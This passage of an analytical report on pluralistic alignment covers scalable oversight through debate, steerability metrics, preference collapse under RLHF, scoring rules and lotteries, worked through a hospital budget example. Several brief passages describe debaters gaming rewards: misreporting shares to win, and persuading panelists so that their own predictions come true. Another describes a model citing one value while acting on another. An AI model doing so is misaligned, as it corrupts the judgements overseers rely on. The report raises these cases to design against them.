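Even the misleading debate brings the non-experts' judgments slightly closer to those of their own experts. Only the last column shows that the non-experts now judge much more like people with different priorities.

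Experts may be hard to find. If one resident in 200 of a town of 50,000 has the necessary knowledge, a view held by 10% of the town would be shared by only about 25 experts, so the researchers would probably have to recruit elsewhere. Training and professional life may also have changed the experts' values. To check for this, the researchers could ask experts and non-experts who hold the view some simple questions that state all the relevant facts. If the experts answer differently from the non-experts, they are a poor standard for that group. The method can also test help only on plans that some expert can check, so using the help on harder plans means trusting that it will keep working.

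### Movement and fidelity

When a perspective belongs to a group whose answers researchers have observed, they can measure how much steering helps. Wu and Bodhwani propose

Δ_g = D(P₀, P_H^g) − D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g).

Here P_H^g is the distribution of answers in group g, P₀ is the model's distribution when nobody specifies a perspective, and P_{s=g} is its distribution when someone asks for the group's view. D is any measure of distance between distributions. Δ_g is how much steering reduces the model's distance from the group, so a positive value means that steering brought the model closer.

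Suppose 60% of residents over 50 favour the drug, 20% the screening and 20% the nurses. When given no perspective to adopt, two systems both answer in the town's proportions of 40%, 35% and 25%, a total variation distance of 0.20 from the older residents' preferences. The hospital then asks each system to answer as a resident over 50.

| | Answers when steered | How far the answers moved | Distance left | Δ_g |
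|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 55% drug, 25% screening, 20% nurses | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| System 2 | 95% drug, 3% screening, 2% nurses | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

System 2 responds much more strongly to the instruction, and in the right direction, so a test that measured only movement would rank it first. But it exaggerates the majority view so much that it ends up further from older residents than it began.

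Some steerability tests measure only how far a model's answers shift when the prompt changes. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) prompted models to favour government power or individual rights, and treated the gap between their answers as their steerability. This is a sensible way to measure how easily a prompt can sway a model, but it doesn't show whether either set of answers matches what anybody believes.

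A system that starts at a distance of 0.60 and ends at 0.40 has a higher Δ_g than System 1, although it represents the group much worse, so researchers should also report the remaining distance. For scalable oversight, the group's answers should be its informed judgements.

Wu and Bodhwani add that the improvement should persist when the instruction is reworded and shouldn't disturb unrelated abilities. If the condition is a value instead of a group, there may be no distribution of answers to compare with, so researchers need other evidence of fidelity, which could come from the judgements of informed people who hold the value.

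### The right answer for the wrong reasons

A system can match a group's choices with different priorities, until a case arises where those priorities lead to different choices. Suppose people who put prevention first give four times as much weight to illnesses prevented as to money saved, and a system does the opposite. If the cheaper programmes usually prevent more illness, the system and the group will usually agree, but they will disagree about an effective, expensive vaccine.

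Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured this difference for organisations. They used a statistical model to estimate how much weight an organisation's past decisions gave to each feature of a case, did the same for AI models deciding the same cases, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. The similarity is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the vaccine example, it is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/17 ≈ 0.47. They call this similarity process alignment, to distinguish it from the output accuracy of the decisions.

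The legal cases were 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. Ten models' process scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models with higher scores tended to be more accurate (r = 0.85). Telling the models how the court weighted the features raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Models that already had high scores improved little.

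The results were different for historical decisions about consumer credit in Germany. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Weller and Barkett conclude that measuring outputs alone can hide which policy a model is following. That is true, but these results are weak evidence that models were right for the wrong reasons. All five models scored between 44% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the cases were good risks and half bad. Their process scores were also low, from −0.25 to 0.06. In the legal cases, where some models did well, accuracy was a fairly good guide to process.

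The method can also find weights only for features the researchers coded, and it assumes that their effects add up. Still, its advantage over reading a debate record is that it doesn't rely on the reasons a model gives. In the credit study, Claude Haiku 4.5 often rated an applicant's foreign-worker status as highly important, although the models' decisions gave it less weight than the bank's did. A debater steered towards prevention might similarly cite prevention in every speech while basing its recommendations on cost.

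### How steerable current models are

Most steerability benchmarks test whether a model can pick the answer that fits a given perspective. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as forums for parents and for people who choose not to have children. GPT-4o used samples of their comments to write over 5,500 questions, along with the answer each community would give. Thirteen models then answered as one community or the other after seeing examples of its views. The best reached about 65% accuracy, compared with 81% for human experts. The four experts chose between two options when checking the answers, but the study's example question has at least three, so the models may be closer to human accuracy than these figures suggest. The models are also more than a year old.

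A more serious concern for pluralism is that GPT-4o wrote these questions alongside prompts designed to bring out contrasts between the communities. A test without questions that both communities answer alike could reward stereotyping.

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs 31,000 scenarios with relevant moral perspectives, such as the right to life in a case of stealing food for orphans. When the target is a demographic group, the majority's answer is scored as correct, so a model gets full marks for giving it even if 40% of the group disagrees. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reports finding no benchmark that tests arbitrary trade-offs between values, and adapts two existing datasets instead. None of these benchmarks tests questions whose answers the group's members would need help to judge.

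Training can also weaken steerability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested them throughout training. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly every new question when nobody specified a view. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. This happened with several common training methods, and on topics that the training hadn't covered.

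Dierking and colleagues then found that the models mostly failed to give the other side's answer because they could no longer identify it, not because they were refusing. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 only to recognise which answer matched which view, its recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept its usual preference. The recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, which may explain some of the recovery.

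The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, but ordinary debate can be one-sided too. In the town where the screening is the Condorcet winner, debaters earn their reward by recommending it every time. If a developer trained a system that way and planned to steer it later, the system might no longer be able to work out what the nurses' supporters wanted. It would be safer to state a perspective in each training question and vary it across questions, so that the system keeps practising all of them.

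### Which perspectives to permit

Someone has to decide which perspectives a system will answer from. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude some, such as hate speech, and admit that the choice can be as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable. A hospital might refuse to let its budget system argue that patients of one religion should wait longer, even if some residents held that view.

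In the credit study, the bank's past decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett told the models how the bank weighted each feature, the models gave more weight to ordinary risk factors, such as the length of the loan, but not to these protected ones. That may be a good result of safety training, or the models may have been unable to adopt the policy properly, since they did so badly at the task. Either way, a bank that thought the system was applying its policy would be mistaken, so a system that declines part of a perspective should disclose that.

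Refusals should also be consistent. It is hard to justify permitting a perspective in one language but not another, yet *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering more in some languages than in others. Gemma 3 27B was easy to steer in all three languages tested.

Dierking and colleagues distinguish between failing to recognise a view and refusing to express it. A hospital may want a system that never argues for religious discrimination but can still recognise it in somebody else's proposal, so it could test the two abilities separately. It could also permit a system to describe more perspectives than it will act on. Explaining how a discriminatory policy would divide the budget could help someone challenge it, while drawing up the waiting list under that policy would carry it out. The people who set these limits should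 publish them and let residents appeal, because a limit on steering can silence an unpopular group as easily as a harmful one.

### Effects on users and other people

Steering may reinforce what users already think. A resident who always asks for the view of someone who puts prevention first will hear good arguments for prevention and few against it. Good oversight reduces the factual part of this problem, since a system that applies the value faithfully will stop recommending the screening if the evidence is against it. But a debate about what prevention implies gives neither debater a reason to ask whether prevention should come first. The system could add the strongest objection from another perspective after its main answer. Researchers could test whether this works by asking users to explain the other side's reasons before and after several weeks of use.

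A system's answers may also affect people who don't steer it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a system that helps doctors take notes, which also affects patients and their families, though they never use it. They advise designers to consider who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed, and to involve the most affected people early.

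In the hospital, a doctor might steer such a system towards brevity, and its answer might leave out details that a patient's next doctor needs. The answer would match the first doctor's priorities, and every judge in the debate might agree that it did. Developers could ask affected people which instructions a doctor shouldn't be able to give, and test the system's answers with patients as well as doctors. The budget is a harder case because the whole town has to live with a single decision, whichever perspective the board asks the system to take.

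## Distributional pluralism as the aim of oversight

The hospital board could ask the system to reflect how the whole town divides instead of choosing one perspective. The term "distributional pluralism" covers two ways of doing this. The system could sample, recommending the drug in 40% of its answers, the screening in 35% and the nurses in 25%. Or it could report, telling everyone who asks that the town divides in those proportions.

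Sorensen and colleagues' definition describes sampling, because the model has to be as likely as the population to give each answer. Reporting percentages fits the definition more loosely, since hardly any resident would answer "What should the hospital fund?" with three percentages. But many of the uses Sorensen and colleagues list, such as piloting surveys, depend on knowing the percentages, and reporting supplies them directly. With a system that samples, the board would have to ask about 100 times to estimate the drug's share with a standard error of 5 points. If the system reports percentages instead, a few lines of code can sample answers from them.

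Debate is poorly suited to training a system that samples, but it could plausibly train one that reports.

### Why rewards do not reproduce shares

If a system is trained to maximize a reward and nothing else constrains the training, it learns to give the highest-reward answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two responses that people prefer by 51% to 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so the trained system never gives the second. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where training nearly eliminates minority preferences.

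Developers usually add a penalty for departing from a starting model q. If π(y) is the probability that the trained system gives answer y, training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)),

where b is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − b log(π(y)/q(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives

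π(y) ∝ q(y) exp(r(y)/b),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The system therefore reproduces the town's shares p(y) only if

r(y) = b log(p(y)/q(y)) + c,

where c is the same for every answer.

The table applies this to a starting model that favours the drug, with b = 0.1 and c = 0. It compares the reward the hospital would need with one it could easily collect by asking a random resident for a first choice and giving the model 1 point for a match.

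| | Drug | Screening | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reward needed to match the town | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Average reward for matching a random resident | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Model trained on that average reward | 74.6% | 22.6% | 2.8% |

The nurses are the least popular option, but recommending them needs the highest reward because the starting model does so too rarely. Ordinary verdicts don't set rewards this way, because judges say which answer they prefer without comparing each answer's share of support in the town with how often the model already gives it. Here, training on residents' first choices increases the total variation distance between the model and the town from 0.20 to 0.35. Verdicts on debates don't supply the right reward either, and training on them without a penalty leads to the lottery derived earlier.

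Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which is larger for answers the system gives less often. The trained system then gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's reward. This matches people's preferences if, as in the reward model, the share who prefer one answer to another is exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). The usual penalty gives the same result only in special cases, such as when b = 1 and the starting model gives every answer equally often.

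The town's preferences don't fit that assumption. If a developer fitted a reward model to comparisons that covered every pair of options equally often, this method would recommend the drug 35% of the time, the screening 38% and the nurses 27% in the town with the cycle. In the town where the screening is the Condorcet winner, it would recommend the drug 24% of the time, the screening 51% and the nurses 25%. The distribution of first choices is the same in both towns, but the distance between it and the recommendations is 0.05 in the first town and 0.16 in the second.

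The bonus also rewards unusual text of any kind, including gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the model failed to write natural sentences, so they restricted the bonus to meaningful responses. The restricted version reduced the divergence between the language model's answers and the reward model's preferences by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B. They measured the match to the reward model, so we can't infer from these results how closely either language model matched people.

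A developer who knew the town's shares well enough to calculate the required reward wouldn't need the reward. Training the model to imitate a representative sample of residents' answers would be simpler, because imitation teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data. Amplification therefore has an advantage over debate, because amplification already trains by imitation. As long as each resident's tree stays separate, the trained model can learn to sample answers in the right proportions.

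### What post-training does to the shares

Imitation also helps to explain why language models often match surveys better before post-training than after it. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared several pairs of models with survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany, and with answers to a personality questionnaire. They used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence:

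JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)).

Both measures are 0 for identical distributions. For Gemma 7B, the distance from the American answers rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after it. The distance also rose in every other comparison except GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where it fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advised caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that the "before" model had received no post-training.

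Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, most of them about how people's answers divide. The standard post-trained version had a higher divergence than the pretrained version in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a set of random draws from an urn.

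They then trained the pretrained models with a different method, Spectrum Tuning. Each training example describes a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and then lists several outputs from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the descriptions or questions. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the likely answers. After that, it can use the earlier outputs to narrow its predictions.

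Spectrum-Tuned models had lower divergence than the pretrained models in 10 of the 21 comparisons, higher divergence in one and no significant difference in the other 10. On global opinion questions, Gemma's divergence was 0.094 before any post-training, 0.270 after standard post-training and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. These divergences aren't directly comparable with the 2024 distances. Spectrum-Tuned models also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for pretrained models.

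The skill carried over to datasets the models had not been trained on. But Spectrum-Tuned models were generally worse than standard post-trained models at tasks with one correct answer. The researchers suggest that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each. The models were also small, and the survey data mostly recorded what people already thought, whereas the aim of oversight is informed judgement.

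A model's outputs can become narrower without moving further from the public's views. Peter and colleagues measured how post-training changed the climate solutions that models mention, using pretrained models as the baseline. This comparison shows which solutions became rarer, but it doesn't show whether the lost variety matched people's views, because a pretrained model's outputs aren't survey data.

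### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, still train with reward models but use several, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The developer trains a separate system on each reward model and samples each answer from a system picked at random according to the weights.

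In the hospital case, three reward models could rank the options as the three groups of residents do, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. This set is perfectly calibrated, and sampling from the three systems by weight would match the town's split of preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that small sets are enough for approximate calibration. Guaranteeing an average squared error of at most ε takes a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but their practical method had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model.

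However, a calibrated set need not match people's first choices. Halpern and colleagues note that different mixtures of preferences can produce the same pairwise shares, so they aim for any calibrated set and don't try to recover the true one. An original example shows how much this can matter. In the town where the screening is the Condorcet winner, the following set is also perfectly calibrated:

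| Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Drug | Screening | Nurses |
| 0.25 | Drug | Nurses | Screening |
| 0.60 | Screening | Nurses | Drug |

The screening beats the drug by 60 to 40 and the nurses by 75 to 25, and the nurses beat the drug by 60 to 40. These margins are exactly the same as the town's. But the resulting systems would recommend the drug 40% of the time, the screening 60% of the time and the nurses never, although a quarter of residents put the nurses first. A developer who wants to match first choices should therefore collect them as well as pairwise comparisons.

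### A debate about the percentages

A system that reports percentages can give the whole distribution in a single answer. If the town divides 40, 35 and 25, the best answer is "40, 35 and 25 percent", and training the system to give it every time does no harm. Reward training tends to make a system settle on one answer, which ruins sampling but is useful when the system reports percentages.

What follows is an original proposal with no experiment behind it yet. The debaters argue about how residents would divide after hearing the arguments:

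1. Each debater estimates the share of residents who would choose each option.
2. They argue about the evidence, and each then submits a final estimate. One might say that 40% would choose the drug. The other might say 20%, because many of its supporters wrongly believe that it adds years of life.
3. For a random sample of questions, the hospital convenes a deliberative panel that hears from independent experts. A scoring rule compares both estimates with the panel's choices and sets the debaters' rewards.
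4. For the other questions, a judge decides which estimate the evidence supports better.

The judge doesn't have to decide whether the hospital should fund the drug. Someone who thinks it should can still accept that only 20% of informed residents would agree.

The reward in step 3 should come from a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports their true probabilities. The Brier score is a common example. It draws one panel member, gives that person's choice the value 1 and the other options 0, and adds up the squared differences from the estimate. Lower scores are better. If the estimate is 40, 35 and 25 percent and the panel member chooses the drug, the penalty is

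(1 − 0.40)² + (0 − 0.35)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.545.

The penalty would be 0.645 for a panel member who chose the screening and 0.845 for one who chose the nurses. If the estimate is correct, the average penalty is 0.40 × 0.545 + 0.35 × 0.645 + 0.25 × 0.845 = 0.655. Any other estimate s raises the average by Σ(s(y) − p(y))². For comparison, the last column of the table shows a simpler, improper rule that rewards a debater with the probability it gave to the panel member's choice.

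| Estimate for drug, screening, nurses | Average Brier penalty (lower is better) | Average reward under the simpler rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.655 | 0.345 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.670 | 0.355 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.200 | 0.400 |

The simpler rule pays debaters to exaggerate the most popular view.

Even with a proper rule, a debater can gain by misreporting the shares if the whole reward goes to whichever debater has the lower penalty. Suppose one debater submits the true shares and the other submits 42, 37 and 21 percent. The second debater has the lower penalty whenever the panel member chooses the drug or the screening, so it wins 75% of the time by understating support for the nurses. The hospital can prevent this by rewarding each debater with the opponent's penalty minus its own. The second debater then loses slightly on average, because its larger losses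 in the other 25% of cases outweigh its small gains.

Larger panels reduce the noise. The hospital would need about 385 panel members to distinguish the true shares from an estimate of 50, 30 and 20 percent on a single question, if the difference must be twice its standard error. Training can average over many questions, so each panel could be smaller, but 200 panels of 100 people would still require 20,000 participants.

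The debaters mustn't know in advance which questions will go to a panel. They also mustn't supply the arguments given to the panel, because a debater who predicted 40% support for the drug could then persuade just enough panelists to make the prediction come true.

If a panel answers a question, a developer could train a single forecaster on it with the scoring rule, without a debate. Debate is needed for questions that no panel answers. To test whether it works for those, the developer can have the judge also rule on the sampled questions before seeing the panel's choices. If the judge usually picks the estimate with the lower penalty, that is some reason to trust its verdicts on questions without a panel.

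Amplification could produce the same kind of estimate. The subquestions might be how residents over 50 would divide after hearing the experts, how younger residents would divide, and what share of the town each group makes up. If 60% of the older half and 20% of the younger half would choose the drug, the total is 40%. The hospital also gets an estimate for each group, which it can check separately.

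### Human judgement as a random oracle

In one theoretical version of debate, debaters already state how likely people are to agree with something. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) aims to limit the honest debater's work, which could grow exponentially in the original theory. Its version is called doubly efficient because the honest debater's work stays manageable and the judge's is much smaller still.

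The model represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. In the version relevant here, the oracle is random and answers yes to each question with some fixed probability. A procedure M consults the oracle as it runs for T steps. Debater A claims that M would output yes with a probability of at least two-thirds, and debater B disputes this.

At each step, A states the probability that the next result is yes. The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to draw the result. B can stop the debate at any step to challenge A's probability. The judge puts the question at that step to human raters many times, and A loses if the share who say yes is too far from the probability A stated. If B never challenges a probability, the final result stands.

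In one example, a researcher wants to combine studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. A says there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in one study. If B objects, raters examine the study, and A wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. A would lose if it claimed 100%, even though most raters see the flaw.

The result depends on a stability condition. M is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes M's probability of outputting yes by less than Kδ. For example, a procedure that needs 50 yes answers in a row succeeds 61% of the time if each answer has a 99% chance of being yes, but only 36% of the time if each has a 98% chance. A change of one percentage point in each answer's probability therefore changes the success rate by about 24 percentage points, so K must be more than 24.

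Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements needed grows with K² and doesn't depend on T. An honest A with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest A with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest B. These bounds hold however much computing power the dishonest debater has. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. If K is small, people need to judge only one disputed step of a very long argument, and only a bounded number of times.

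That number can still be enormous. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, or 400 for every resident of a town of 50,000. Those constants come from a proof and nobody has tuned them for practice, so a real test might use far fewer ratings and accept a weaker guarantee. The theorem also assumes the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether less accurate debaters would suffice.

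The randomness in this debate model was introduced to capture the fuzziness of human judgement. This report's own interpretation is that it can also represent variation between people. Each question goes to a randomly chosen resident, and the probability of a yes is the share of residents who would say yes. Debaters then win by correctly stating how residents are divided, which is close to the debate about percentages.

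This reading has two limits. First, the theorem covers only questions where M outputs yes more than two-thirds of the time or less than a third, so it doesn't cover an even split among residents about what to fund. The hospital could instead ask whether at least 30% of residents favour the drug, which has a definite answer. Second, the oracle answers each question independently, so M can mix different residents' values, as amplification does when a different random resident answers each subquestion. The debate would confirm the share of residents who say yes to each question without revealing that the combined result misrepresents the town. Asking one resident for a complete recommendation would avoid this mixing.

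### Measuring the match

Total variation distance can't distinguish a slightly wrong share from a missing one. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers split 70, 20 and 10 percent and a model whose answers split 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.10, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A second model that split 60, 30 and 10 would be at the same distance but would still give all three answers.

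Jensen–Shannon divergence distinguishes the two models. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.057 for the model that omits an answer and 0.010 for the model that includes all three. Both numbers still look small, and neither shows which answer is missing, so researchers should also list the answers that a model leaves out. A logarithmic scoring rule is stricter because it scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed answer, which makes the penalty infinite if that probability was zero.

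As the earlier hospital example showed, a system can match the town overall while being wrong about both older and younger residents. Researchers can expose such errors by reporting the average distance across groups and the distance for the worst-served group. Even a system that does well on each group can understate the differences between groups. Suppose one town favours the drug over the screening by 60 to 40, another favours the screening by 60 to 40, and a system predicts the correct favourite in each town but by only 52 to 48. Each prediction is within 0.08 of the town's actual distribution, but the distance between the two predictions is 0.04, compared with 0.20 between the towns.

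All these measures also pick up sampling noise in the human data. If a panel of 100 people is drawn from a town whose views split 40, 35 and 25 percent, even a system that matches the town exactly will be at an average distance of about 0.056 from the panel. With 1,000 people, the distance falls to about 0.018. Differences between systems that are smaller than this may be due to chance.

Since sampling and reporting are different abilities, a test should measure both against the same panel. The testers could ask the model for percentages, then ask the original question in 1,000 separate conversations and count the answers. Suppose the distance from the panel is 0.03 for the reported shares and 0.60 for the sampled answers. The board could use the system's stated percentages to estimate public opinion, but the developer shouldn't claim that the system's recommendations represent the town.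 If the distances were reversed, the board could estimate the town's views by counting sampled answers, but it should ignore the stated percentages.

### When proportional answers do harm

If a system samples its answers, two people who ask the same question may get different advice. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is unsuitable where a system's behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support. People may also keep asking until they get the answer they want. If the system recommends nurses 25% of the time, someone who asks five times has a 76% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. A system that reports percentages can give everyone the same answer.

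Another objection is that a proportional system repeats harmful views as often as people hold them. If 10% of residents want the hospital to offer a dangerous treatment, the system recommends it to one user in ten. Sorensen and colleagues suggest allowing only reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. The system's answers would then match the views of the other 90% of residents and be at a distance of 0.10 from those of the whole town. The developer should disclose that it excluded the dangerous answer.

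Halpern and colleagues offer a different filter, which removes reward models that disagree with the population much more than the best one does. They show that a developer can do this without losing too much calibration. The filter protects against extreme outliers, but how unusual a view is tells us little about how harmful it is, since harmless views can be eccentric and dangerous ones popular.

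Reporting the percentage reduces the problem, because telling a patient that 10% of residents want a treatment is different from recommending it. The figure might still make the treatment seem respectable, so the system should also state the evidence against it.

### Where informed shares would come from

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has survey data on informed judgement for most of the questions that need scalable oversight. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether data exist on how often people give each answer to many open-ended questions. Panels could supply some of this data, but only for questions that residents can understand after a few days with experts. If a staffing plan is still too complex for them by then, their verdicts may be no better informed than poll answers.

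The hospital could test how accurate a system's estimates are beyond the panels it trained on. Some test panels should cover topics absent from training, because a system may predict answers to new questions about screening well and still fail on questions about end-of-life care. Spectrum Tuning's results on unfamiliar datasets are mildly encouraging, but predicting how arguments will change people's minds is probably harder than predicting what they already think.

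Informed shares may also depend on which experts the panel hears. To find out, the hospital could run two panels on the same question, giving each different experts and materials that meet its standard of balance. If 20% of one panel chooses the drug and 32% of the other does, and the panels are large enough to rule out chance, there is no single informed share to report. The system should then report a range of about 20% to 32%, along with the arguments that caused the difference.

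## Choosing one action for people who disagree

Even if the hospital knew exactly how opinion was divided among informed residents, it would still have to spend the grant on one option. An AI system that makes or recommends such a decision has to choose one action on behalf of everyone, which leaves less room for all three forms of pluralism.

Overton pluralism can still apply to the reasons a system gives for its choice. A system that recommends the screening can also set out the best case for the drug and for the nurses, and state who loses by the decision. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, describes a system designed to do something similar. AI agents taking different stakeholders' perspectives deliberate about a policy, and if they fail to agree, the system reports the disagreement and the reasons and figures behind each position. Supporters of the nurses could then check that their case had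 been considered, even though the decision went against them.

Steerable pluralism fails here because choosing the perspective largely settles the result. If the board asks what to fund on the assumption that prevention matters most, it has more or less chosen the screening, and acting on a faithful answer imposes that priority on residents who reject it. Steering is still useful earlier, when each group wants help with its own proposal.

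Distributional pluralism becomes a lottery, with each option's odds equal to the share of the town that favors it. If the same grant came every year, the hospital could instead fund the drug in 8 years out of 20, the screening in 7 and the nurses in 5, though this would be little use to a patient who needs the drug now.

### Drawing lots

A lottery gives a minority that would lose every vote a chance in proportion to its size. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) makes two arguments for lotteries. The first, from the philosopher John Broome, is that when more people deserve a good than can receive it, giving everyone a chance best respects each person's claim. The second is that a fixed rule overstates how certain its designers are. If the hospital's data understate one group's needs, a fixed rule may pass over that group every time, while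 a lottery will sometimes choose it.

Broome's argument suits patients competing for the last dose of a drug better than residents arguing over a budget. Patients have a claim to treatment because they need it, while a resident who merely favours the drug has a claim to a say in the decision, which an ordinary vote might satisfy.

Lotteries can also discourage strategic voting. Suppose the hospital draws one resident at random and funds that person's first choice, a method called random dictatorship. Residents have no reason to name anything but their favourite, because their answer matters only if the hospital draws them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that this also holds in its mathematical model of AI alignment. The odds in the maximal lottery that debaters may settle on depend instead on pairwise votes.

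A lottery may also raise the worst-off group's expected rating. If two equal groups each rate their own option 9 out of 10 and the other group's option 1, any fixed choice leaves one group with a 1. A coin toss gives both an expected rating of 5, although one group still ends up with an option it rates 1. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) similarly finds that randomised decisions bring the largest gains when the aim is egalitarian.

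The same two groups might both rate a third option 8. Random dictatorship would never choose it because it is nobody's favourite, so each group's expected rating would be 5 instead of 8. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also proves that there is no limit to how far random dictatorship can fall short of the best achievable welfare.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) raises the problem of a "doomsday button". A proportional lottery might press the button even if only a small share of the vote favours it, and repeated draws make this almost certain eventually. With a 1% chance per draw, the probability reaches 63% after 100 draws. The paper suggests, as one remedy, drawing only once to choose a whole policy before deployment. The hospital could also limit the draw to reasonable options.

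A lottery therefore seems most defensible when all the remaining options are reasonable and nobody can find a compromise that most people prefer to it. The hospital should hold the draw in public, since residents can't tell whether an AI system's recommendation was random.

### Jurors and welfare functions

To look for a compromise, the hospital needs to know how much each person likes each action. Sorensen and colleagues propose a way to use such information in benchmarks. They define a jury as the set of people a benchmark should represent. Juror i rates response y to question x with a number, jᵢ(x, y), and a welfare function w combines the ratings into one number. A benchmark is jury-pluralistic if it explicitly measures each juror's ratings to maximise w.

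They suggest a family of welfare functions with a parameter α, which sets the aversion to inequality:

w = [(1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)), where n is the number of jurors.

When α is 0, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It is undefined at α = 1, where the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n ratings) is used instead. As α goes to infinity, the result approaches the lowest rating, so only the worst-off juror counts.

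Suppose three jurors rate two actions from 1 to 10:

| | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action X | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 1 |
| Action Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 | 5.65 | 5 |

X has the higher mean rating, while Y has the higher geometric mean and the higher minimum. A fairly mild aversion to inequality, with α at about 0.39, is enough to switch the decision from X to Y.

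If the jurors vote, X wins by two to one. The vote doesn't take into account that juror 3 loses four points under X while the others gain three each. X would also win a debate between advocates of X and Y before this panel, and optimal debaters would learn to recommend it. So a debate judged by a voting panel includes a rule for weighing one person's loss against another's gain, even if the developer added the panel only to cancel out individual judges' errors.

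*Optimal Voting* (2026) identifies which welfare functions particular voting rules promote. It proves that, among rules that award points by rank, plurality voting, which elects the option with the most first choices, is best on average in large electorates for maximising the rating of the most satisfied voter. A corresponding theorem links maximising the rating of the least satisfied voter to avoiding last places. In the hospital case, plurality voting would choose the drug, while a rule that avoids last places would choose the screening.

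The voting rule matters more when jurors differ. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulated 30-person juries with the values of different centuries and applied four voting rules. On a question about gender equality, all four rules picked the same response in all 200 random draws of a sixteenth-century jury. When the jury mixed people from three periods, the rules agreed in only one case out of three.

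A developer who wanted debate to favour Y could change the reward. In a new, untested design, each juror privately rates both actions after the debate, and each debater earns the welfare score of its own action minus the score of its opponent's action. If the welfare score is a geometric mean, the advocate of Y would earn about 1.32 and the advocate of X would lose the same amount. Debaters would then have a reason to look for actions that nobody strongly opposes. In amplification, each group's separate tree could rate every action by that group's values, and a final step could combine the ratings.

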